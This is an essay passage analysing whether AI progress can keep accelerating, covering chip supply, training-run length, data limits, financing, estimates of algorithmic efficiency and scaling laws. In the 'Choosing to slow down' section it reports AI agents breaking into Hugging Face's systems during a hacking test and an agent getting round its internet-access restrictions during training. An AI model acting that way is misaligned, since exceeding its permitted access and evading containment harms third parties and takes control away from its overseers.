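In 2024, Epoch AI was more concerned about advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory than about production of the processors themselves. Advanced packaging joins processors and memory into a single unit, and high-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that keeps an AI chip supplied with data. Based on manufacturers' plans, Epoch AI estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could be available for one developer's training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

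Manufacturers have expanded quickly since then, and buyers still want more than they can get. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January that it would spend up to 56 billion dollars on capacity in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, which are Google-designed AI chips, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.

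Demand has grown faster still. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated how many tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write) the world's chips could process. Supply was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, according to the summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The two are hard to compare directly, but the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, as one would expect in a shortage.

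High prices give manufacturers a reason to build more factories, so a shortage tends to end, but only as fast as they can build them. Until then, developers must divide a limited supply of chips between serving customers and training new models. Demand for tokens is growing tenfold a year, so serving customers will likely take a larger share.

### How long a run should last

Making training runs longer helps only up to a point. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early with today's chips and algorithms, or start later with better ones. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L ending on that date is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g.

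Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The combined growth rate, g, is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4 a year, and the best length for a training run is 1/g, or just over 0.71 years. This matches the institute's median estimate of 8.6 months, which has a confidence interval of about 6 to 14 months. A longer run would be wasteful because a rival who started later, with better hardware and algorithms, could overtake it. If run lengths grow 1.4-fold a year, they would reach this limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

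Unless developers make up for it, fivefold growth would then fall to 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6-fold. They can do so by using more chips, including newly bought ones added in the middle of a run, but growth would then depend again on power, factories and budgets. The slowdown may also be gradual. In its work on power demand, Epoch AI expected run lengths to grow only 10 to 20 per cent a year through 2030, because developers who want to try new ideas often can't commit their chips to one run for most of a year.

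### Human-written text

Pre-training depends on text that people wrote, and the amount they write doesn't grow fivefold each year. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI put the indexed web at about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected it to grow by 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data. After allowing for quality and for using the same text several times, Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training.

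Those two figures differ by a factor of 50, but the corresponding training runs differ in compute by a factor of more than 3,000. A developer with more text will also train a larger model on it, so usable compute rises roughly with the square of the data. A developer who uses five times as much compute therefore needs only about 2.2 times as much text. But if the need for text grows by that factor every year, it will soon use up the web, which grows by only half in six years.

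*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, combines this limit with the limits on compute. It predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Matching the progress from the roughly six years of scaling since ChatGPT would then take another 20 to 25 years. Developers would have to make that progress without new natural text, because this decade's training runs will already have used the available stock.

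The usual reply is that models can produce the data themselves. Genewein and colleagues note that a model trained naively on its own output stops improving and may get worse. They see more promise in letting a model spend extra computation on a problem, keeping the better answers, and training the next model on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess and Go in much this way. Simulated environments are another source of data, and developers can get more data from either source by using more compute. Genewein and colleagues add that training on artificial tasks has begun to use as much compute as pre-training, previously the most compute-intensive stage, or even more. They expect a shortage of data to slow progress rather than stop it.

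I find that persuasive for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

It is weaker for fields such as history or management, where nobody has an automatic way to tell a better answer from a worse one.

### Money

Estimates of the cost of leading AI supercomputers vary widely. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports an Epoch AI projection that the leading machine of June 2030 will need 2 million chips, 9 gigawatts and 200 billion dollars, or about 22 billion dollars per gigawatt. Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost about 32 billion dollars per gigawatt on Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the cost at up to 50 billion dollars per gigawatt, which would bring the 2030 machine to as much as 450 billion dollars.

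The Information gives Huang's estimate in a write-up of a panel on AI finance, where it calls capital, not compute, the main bottleneck. The panellists were executives of Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, companies that rent out AI chips and must raise large sums to buy them. Financing looks easier for the largest developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic's build-out, which costs far more than the company earns, and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

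How long the growth in computing power can last depends mainly on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from 13 billion dollars in August 2025 to over 40 billion a year later. Anthropic's grew from 1 billion to 9 billion during 2025 and more than tripled in the following quarter. Spending on compute has risen at a similar pace, about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Investors can keep financing this spending as long as revenue keeps up. But if OpenAI's revenue kept tripling every year, it would pass a trillion dollars a year in 2029, and few companies have ever had annual revenue of even half that.

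### The frontier's share of the world's chips

The computing used in the largest training runs can't keep growing fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold. At those rates, the largest run's share of the world's AI computing doubles every year, and it can't exceed 100 per cent.

A single training run still uses only a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation at the end of 2025. Running for a year at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 0.25 per cent of that. Between eight and nine doublings would bring the share to 100 per cent, in about 2034. Growth will hit a practical limit sooner, because no developer will get all the world's chips. In 2024 Epoch AI guessed that a single run might use at most 26 per cent of the capacity of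 AI data centres, a share that would be reached around 2032.

The leading developers' total compute has less room to grow. In You's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly their combined share at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five. If the world's total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, the two companies would need all of it by the middle of 2029.

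After that, the world's buyers would have to multiply their spending by 2.7 each year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year, because chip performance per dollar improves only 1.49-fold a year. You takes 1 trillion dollars as a possible starting point in 2027. Spending would then reach about 19 trillion dollars in 2030 and 139 trillion in 2032, which is more than the world economy produces in a year today. You concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

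This is a problem for the argument that machines will soon replace humans. If machines aren't transforming the economy by about 2030, the growth in computing power that was supposed to make them capable of it slows down. Some growth would continue, because chips would still improve and even a constant budget would add to the world's stock of them for years. But a forecaster who needs several more orders of magnitude after 2030 can't simply assume that growth will continue at the rate of the early 2020s.

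### Choosing to slow down

The largest developers have paused some training by choice, but shortages haven't yet forced them to. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning (training by reward) run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

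OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access during training. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that the pause covered all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

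Some heads of AI companies want to slow progress deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown among the possible bottlenecks, but warn that economic pressure and international rivalry may override it. Semafor reported an example from Anthropic itself, which had already dropped a pledge in February to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

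Short pauses hardly change the growth in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 6 per cent in two weeks. A company can also keep buying chips while it pauses training. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute in the same quarter as its pause. When training resumes, the next run can be as large as it would have been without the pause. To slow the growth noticeably, a pause would have to last much longer or extend to chips and data centres.

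Local opposition directly affects data centres. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition as tightening constraints in the United States, which had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Some places have imposed moratoria on new sites, and Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46* lists a Heatmap headline about lawsuits that call such moratoria unconstitutional. Developers refused in one place can build elsewhere. China is trying to close the gap with the United States, and Gulf states are offering energy and capital to attract developers, so a refusal in one American county may move a data centre without reducing the world's computing power.

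## What "algorithmic complexity" means, and how fast algorithms improve

Better algorithms could partly offset slower growth in computing power, because a developer who needs half as much compute for the same result needs half as many chips. Popular versions of the argument that machines will soon replace humans sometimes describe this progress as growing "algorithmic complexity". This misleading term can refer to how hard a problem is, how long a program has to be, how large and opaque a model is, or, loosely, how efficient an algorithm is. Only efficiency supports premise 2, and a more efficient algorithm is often less complex in the other senses.

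### Four meanings of complexity

Computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the size of its input. Sorting n names by comparing every name with every other takes about n² steps, or a trillion for a million names. Merge sort, which sorts short stretches and then combines them, takes about n log₂ n steps, or 20 million. For some problems, the best known algorithms take around 2ⁿ steps. Faster computers barely help with these, since ten times as much compute raises the largest manageable n by only about 3.3. Theorists call a problem intractable if no algorithm can solve it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Complexity is a property of the problem, so progress in AI doesn't change it, and it matters to the argument only as a possible obstacle.

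Textbooks use "algorithmic complexity" as another name for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A short program can print a million digits of pi, so those digits have low Kolmogorov complexity. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Random noise therefore scores highest, which makes Kolmogorov complexity a poor measure of progress. It also ignores running time, even though a very short program may run for centuries.

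Most people who call an AI model complex probably mean that it is large and opaque. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and even its developers can't explain in detail how those values produce an answer. But a larger model doesn't necessarily have a better algorithm. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, while its gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, has about 21 billion. Training them took about the same amount of compute, yet the smaller model does much better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

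Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute an algorithm needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do what previously took twice as many. According to premise 2, this efficiency grows exponentially.

### How researchers measure efficiency

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) counts one algorithm as twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark score with half the compute. To measure how fast algorithms improve, researchers can pick a score, find models that reached it in different years, and see how fast the necessary compute fell.

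Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the network whose success at recognising images in 2012 helped start the current boom. The compute needed halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by 68 per cent a year. They credited most of the gain to a few fairly general ideas, such as using fewer connections and adding shortcuts past some of a network's layers. But they measured only tasks on which researchers had spent heavily and made obvious progress. They thought the same ideas might bring only small gains on certain reasoning tasks.

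The estimated pace of progress depends heavily on the score used to compare algorithms. An old algorithm can reach an easy score with a little extra compute but might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so newer algorithms appear to save much more compute when the score is hard. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice of score alone could change the estimate for image recognition by about a factor of ten.

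### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and his co-authors fitted formulas relating the performance of 231 models to their size, training data and date. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. They attributed 5 to 40 per cent of the improvement in performance to new algorithms and the rest to more compute and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range for efficiency growth, 2 to 6 times a year.

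Ho's later work covers newer models. Benchmarks stop being informative once models approach perfect scores, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single capability score for 179 models. They then fitted the formula

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k describes how much capability additional compute buys, and b describes the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same score with exp(Δb/k) times less compute. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation at several sizes with the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6.

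That sixfold figure depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold progress a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold progress. When k is lower, compute seems to add less capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed improvement to algorithms. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals range from no progress to a fiftyfold gain each year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each level of capability, the paper fits a line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. Averaging the slopes with subjective weights gives 60-fold progress a year, while the median slope gives 16-fold.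 The paper's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running models rather than training them. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, and estimated how fast the price of a given score fell between April 2024 and late 2025. For the models that offered the best performance for their price, it fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Competition between sellers and cheaper chips caused some of that fall. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since sellers of those can't charge much more than the computing costs. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left about 3-fold a year for better algorithms. The price decline varied a lot with quality.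 On a test of graduate-level science, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

Experiments on small models give much lower figures. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach used records from a public contest in which programmers try to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 as fast as possible. The contest fixes the data, the model's approximate size and the performance it must reach, so the gains come from the algorithm and from better use of the chips. Better use of the chips added only about 10 per cent over the whole contest. Gundlach estimates that efficiency grew about 1.6-fold a year, counting from GPT-2's release in 2019.

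Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, varied the data as well. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, and trained small models with combinations of the two. Going from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year.

| Estimate | What became more efficient | Gain per year | Range |
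|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (2024) | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 5.3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open models, 2024–2025 | 3× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | Training of the most capable models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | Matching an earlier level of capability, 2023–2025 | 60× (median 16×) | 2× to 200× (forecast) |
| Gundlach | Training a small model on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | – |
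| Patel and Han | Training small models with newer recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49× to 1.65× |

### Why the estimates disagree

Several of these numbers are similar only by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three well-known figures of 3 to 4 times a year: Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, the price study's, and one from Amodei of Anthropic. Epoch AI and Amodei were describing training, while the price study describes the cost of running a finished model. The essay suggests that running costs fall mostly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small models therefore improve as the largest ones do.

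Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. But somebody had to train BERT first. Epoch AI points out that a developer whose largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP can't use distillation to reach a new level of capability with the same 10^25 FLOP. This limits what we can infer from MIRI's estimate about when human-level AI will arrive. At a rate of 60-fold a year, rivals would catch up very quickly once someone had built a powerful system, but the first such system wouldn't necessarily arrive 60 times sooner, nor would the leading developer's own efficiency necessarily grow at that rate.

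Thin data can also produce extreme results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the improvement would be 5^12, or about 244 million. Researchers can discard such cases, but many of the other slopes are based on only a handful of models. The statistical approach has a different problem. Epoch AI's 2024 model assumes that all developers are equally efficient at any given date, but *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that they can differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. Parker Whitfill criticizes this assumption and calculates that the true rate of improvement could be as much as nine times slower. Ho now calls the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

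Some estimates of algorithmic progress include gains from better data. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these gains are the larger part, and small-scale experiments by Patel and Han support this. Replacing 2019 text with 2025 text made training 12 times as efficient, and replacing 2019 training recipes with 2025 ones made it 3.7 times as efficient. The gains overlap, so the two changes together made training only about 15 times as efficient, rather than the 44 times expected from multiplying them. The 2019 text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the 2025 text from a far larger scrape that a trained classifier had filtered for quality. Patel and Han warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from text of mixed quality. Most of the collections they tested were also different selections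 from the same web archive, and better selection can't keep improving a fixed archive forever.

However, most of the estimates largely leave out post-training, which tends to make them too low. Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on post-training, yet it has brought much of the recent progress, including the roughly tenfold saving from reasoning models. Allowing for this, Ho guesses in Epoch AI's review that efficiency now grows about 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 50-fold.

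He also gives a good reason to doubt his own guess. OpenAI released GPT-2 almost six years before the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient. It has several improvements, but the two are recognisably the same kind of network, and it is hard to see where a factor of a million would come from.

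### Gains that grow with scale

A possible answer is that a few old ideas become more valuable as models get larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by trying to reproduce the progress measured in a 2024 Epoch AI study, which implied that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, swapped its improvements one at a time for older methods, and measured how much more compute it then needed.

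Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together saved only a factor of 7.9, because some of their effects overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the improvements could explain a gain of less than a hundredfold in small models.

They then compared Transformer and LSTM networks of different sizes. The Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The LSTM is older and reads text one piece at a time. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 was less efficient than a modern one, but by about the same factor at every size.

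The mathematics is short. Suppose that a model's error, apart from the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of its training compute:

error = A × C^(−a)

The constant A and the exponent a depend on the algorithm. If a new algorithm has the same exponent but a smaller A, it cuts the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. If it has a larger exponent, say a₂ instead of a₁, the old algorithm needs compute proportional to C^(a₂/a₁) to match a new model trained with compute C. This reduction factor is proportional to C^(a₂/a₁ − 1), so it grows as developers train with more compute, even without new algorithms.

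Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the amount of compute that developers typically used for notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that scale, the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold. The Transformer accounts for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 comes from a correction made in 2022, when DeepMind researchers showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. This correction also matters more in larger runs. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the gain.

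Efficiency can improve steadily each year without a steady supply of new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern models with a refinement called mixture-of-experts, which uses only part of the network for each piece of text. If training compute grows from one model to the next along the historical trend, the models' advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two. One could therefore report exponential progress or none from the same models, depending on which older algorithm one compares them with.

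The extrapolation is the weak point, because the 2023 figures are for about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM experiments, which used less than 10^17 FLOP. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the estimated gain. Epoch AI describes earlier results from the same project in which the gain at 10^23 FLOP exceeded 20,000-fold. The larger amount of compute explains only part of the difference from 3,360. When Gundlach and colleagues alter the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain. But few people have tried to scale LSTMs well, and better settings might narrow the gap.

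Their account also stops in 2023. Epoch AI notes that models have since improved in a year when training compute grew little, which better data or post-training would explain more easily than scale. Scale probably explains a large part of the older gains and an unknown part of the recent ones. The "Secret Sauce" paper supports a similar conclusion with different evidence, finding that shared improvements in algorithms multiplied efficiency by 7.5 while the compute behind the leading models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

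### Multiplying the two growth rates

Effective compute combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency, and those gains are measured from a reference year. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP, using methods ten times as efficient as those of the reference year, has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, which is how much a developer would have needed to match it with the older methods.

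Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5, 2.5 and 3 to get yearly growth of 11.25-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 3, the factor for better algorithms. Replacing it with Gundlach's 1.6 for small models gives 6-fold yearly growth, using the 6 from Ho and colleagues gives 22.5-fold, and using MIRI's 60 gives 225-fold.

Because growth compounds, ten years at 22.5-fold a year yields about 550,000 times as much effective compute as ten years at 6-fold. The choice of rate has a smaller effect on forecast dates. A forecaster who thinks human-level AI needs another thousandfold increase would expect to wait 3.9 years at the lower rate and 2.2 years at the higher one.

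Genewein and colleagues cite the AlexNet results among their evidence for threefold progress a year, but the halving time that Hernandez and Brown found corresponds to only about 1.7-fold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, giving the most weight to the cost of running models, and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. He found that the sources disagreed by an order of magnitude.

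Multiplying compute growth by efficiency gains can also count the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company whose chips run at 60 per cent of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, and the added communication between them cuts this to 40 per cent. Its engineers then rewrite the software and bring the figure back to 60, which they might reasonably call a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But someone who estimates the company's compute from its number of chips, assuming 60 per cent throughout, has already counted that gain.

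A larger problem arises if efficiency depends on scale. Multiplying the growth rates assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute grew more slowly. In the comparison with LSTMs, compute grows 4.1-fold a year and efficiency 1.63-fold, so efficiency rises roughly as the cube root of compute. Suppose developers stopped increasing their budgets and relied on chips improving 1.49-fold a year. If the two rates were independent, effective compute would still grow 2.4-fold a year, and a thousandfold increase would take just under eight years. If all of the efficiency gain came from scale, efficiency would grow only about 1.15-fold a year, and the same increase in effective compute would take about thirteen years.

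The truth is probably somewhere between these cases, because researchers keep finding improvements that work at a fixed scale. Gundlach's contest is evidence of that. But forecasters can't count on algorithms to sustain progress after growth in compute slows, because the two aren't fully independent. Premise 2 holds in the sense that the same compute achieves more each year, but the evidence for rates well above twofold comes mostly from periods when compute was also growing quickly.

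### Is human-like cognition too hard to learn?

Some critics think that no realistic growth in effective compute would be enough. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her co-authors argue this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), using computational complexity. They imagine an engineer who can sample as much data on human behaviour as she likes and use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program of limited length that responds to situations as humans do. The match only has to be better than chance by a meaningful margin.

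They call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable. The proof works by reduction. If the engineer had an efficient method for her task, computer scientists could use it to efficiently solve another problem that they have strong reasons to think is intractable. That problem is to tell whether a short program can predict some data perfectly, or whether no such program does better than chance. The result depends on an assumption that most theorists accept but nobody has proved, a slightly stronger version of the claim that P is not equal to NP.

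If the theorem applied to real AI, premise 2 would matter little. When the work required grows as 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the problem, a tenfold increase in effective compute each year raises the n a developer can handle by only about 3.3 a year. Exponential growth in compute would therefore produce only slow, linear growth in problem size. Van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that human-like AI will not arrive soon by this route, although they accept that it may be possible in principle.

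In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, a reply published later in 2024, Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The reduction requires a learning method that works on any distribution of situations and responses the other problem supplies, including deliberately awkward ones. Human behaviour is highly structured, and a method may learn it efficiently while failing on other data. To repair the proof, one would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour belongs among the hard cases, and deal with inductive bias, the tendency of each learning method to find some patterns more easily than others.

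This reply is convincing as an answer to the proof. Intractability results usually describe the worst case, and the cases that come up in practice are often easier. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in the late 1980s that training even a network of three neurons is NP-complete in general, so nobody expects an efficient method that always works. Engineers can now train networks with billions of parameters because they only need good solutions to the problems they actually have. However, Guerzhoy's reply doesn't show that learning human-like cognition is easy, and leaves that question to experiment.

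The replacement argument also requires less than van Rooij's engineer does, since the engineer's program has to behave like a human. To displace people from a job, a machine only has to do the work well enough and cheaply enough, and it can use quite different methods. Chess programs, for example, beat every human player without choosing moves the way people do.

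## Whether more compute means more capability

A machine needs abilities to take over someone's job, and effective compute is only an input to those abilities. Premise 3 links the two. The best evidence for it concerns how well models predict text, which researchers can measure precisely. The evidence is weaker for test scores and weakest for useful work.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, size or data. For a language model, the error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it hasn't seen. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and his colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of training compute, over many orders of magnitude:

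L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 (just over a million) times as much compute. That increase would take 8.6 years if the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, or six years if effective compute grows tenfold a year.

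Each further 11 per cent reduction in loss therefore takes ten times as much compute as the last. But the loss falls regularly enough for a developer to estimate a huge training run's loss from small runs before paying for it. Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range, and cite cases where the simple formula fails.

### Small drops in loss, large gains in ability

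In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of several of the company's models on a fixed set of text. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI saw new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge in models with a loss below 0.8. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and the first groundbreaking results came from a model with a loss of about 0.76.

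From GPT-4 to that model, the loss fell by only 16 per cent. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability rose from 40 to 47 per cent. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the better model gives a passage of a hundred tokens about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

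Some of the loss can never go away, because nobody can predict which name a novelist will choose for a character. If this unavoidable part were 0.6 on OpenAI's text (an invented figure), the avoidable part would have fallen from 0.31 to 0.16, or by nearly half. The later gains probably also matter more, because a model learns spelling and common phrases early in training and then has to improve on tokens that are harder to predict, such as the result of a long calculation.

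Long tasks magnify small improvements. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1 per cent of steps has an even chance of completing a task of 69 steps. If it makes one on 0.5 per cent of steps, it has the same chance of completing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the length of task. This doesn't fully explain why models can complete longer tasks than before. If the error rate per step fell only in proportion to the loss, ten times as much compute would lengthen the tasks by just 12 per cent, and they have been getting longer much faster than that. Errors on important steps must be falling faster than the average loss, or models must be getting better at noticing and correcting their mistakes.

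A forecaster can extrapolate the loss correctly without knowing which abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be.

It also misses much of the progress. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The improvement between them came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Mowshowitz also doubts that the drop in loss necessarily caused the jump in mathematical performance, since everything else was improving at the same time. OpenAI admits that it tested on a small set of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

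### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on compute comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that can exploit more computing power eventually beat methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In chess, for example, many researchers had tried to encode what good players understand, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with compute.

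But brute-force search soon requires too much compute. A chess player typically has about 35 legal moves, so looking one move further ahead takes about 35 times as much work. A thousand times as much compute lets a program look just under two moves further. The standard method for skipping lines of play that can't affect the result at most doubles that gain. In Go, with about 250 legal moves, the same thousandfold increase adds little more than one move, and Go programs stayed weak through decades of faster computers. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 because its neural networks had learned which moves were worth examining. It used a great deal of compute, but the compute would have achieved little without the better search.

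Sutton's lesson therefore supports premise 3 only for methods that can make good use of extra compute. The older LSTM networks also improve with compute, but less than Transformers do. The lesson also does not give a growth rate, and Sutton chose his examples after it was known which methods had scaled.

### The same progress as a line and as an exponential

Whether capability grows exponentially depends partly on the scale used to measure it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score, which is 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line, at 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, instead measures the length of the longest tasks a model can complete, and finds that this length doubles every few months.

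The mathematics of such an index explains the difference. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers use this formula for a mathematics index on a scale comparable with the ECI:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model answers a question correctly, θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The odds of a correct answer, P/(1 − P), are e^(a(θ − b)). Adding a fixed amount to θ multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, so a steady rise in θ is the same as exponential growth in the odds.

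The ECI and METR's measure can also be roughly converted into each other. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that, among the models METR tested, the task length at 80 per cent success doubles with about every five ECI points. At 14 points a year, task length would double every 4.3 months. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which would mean a doubling every 3.7 months.

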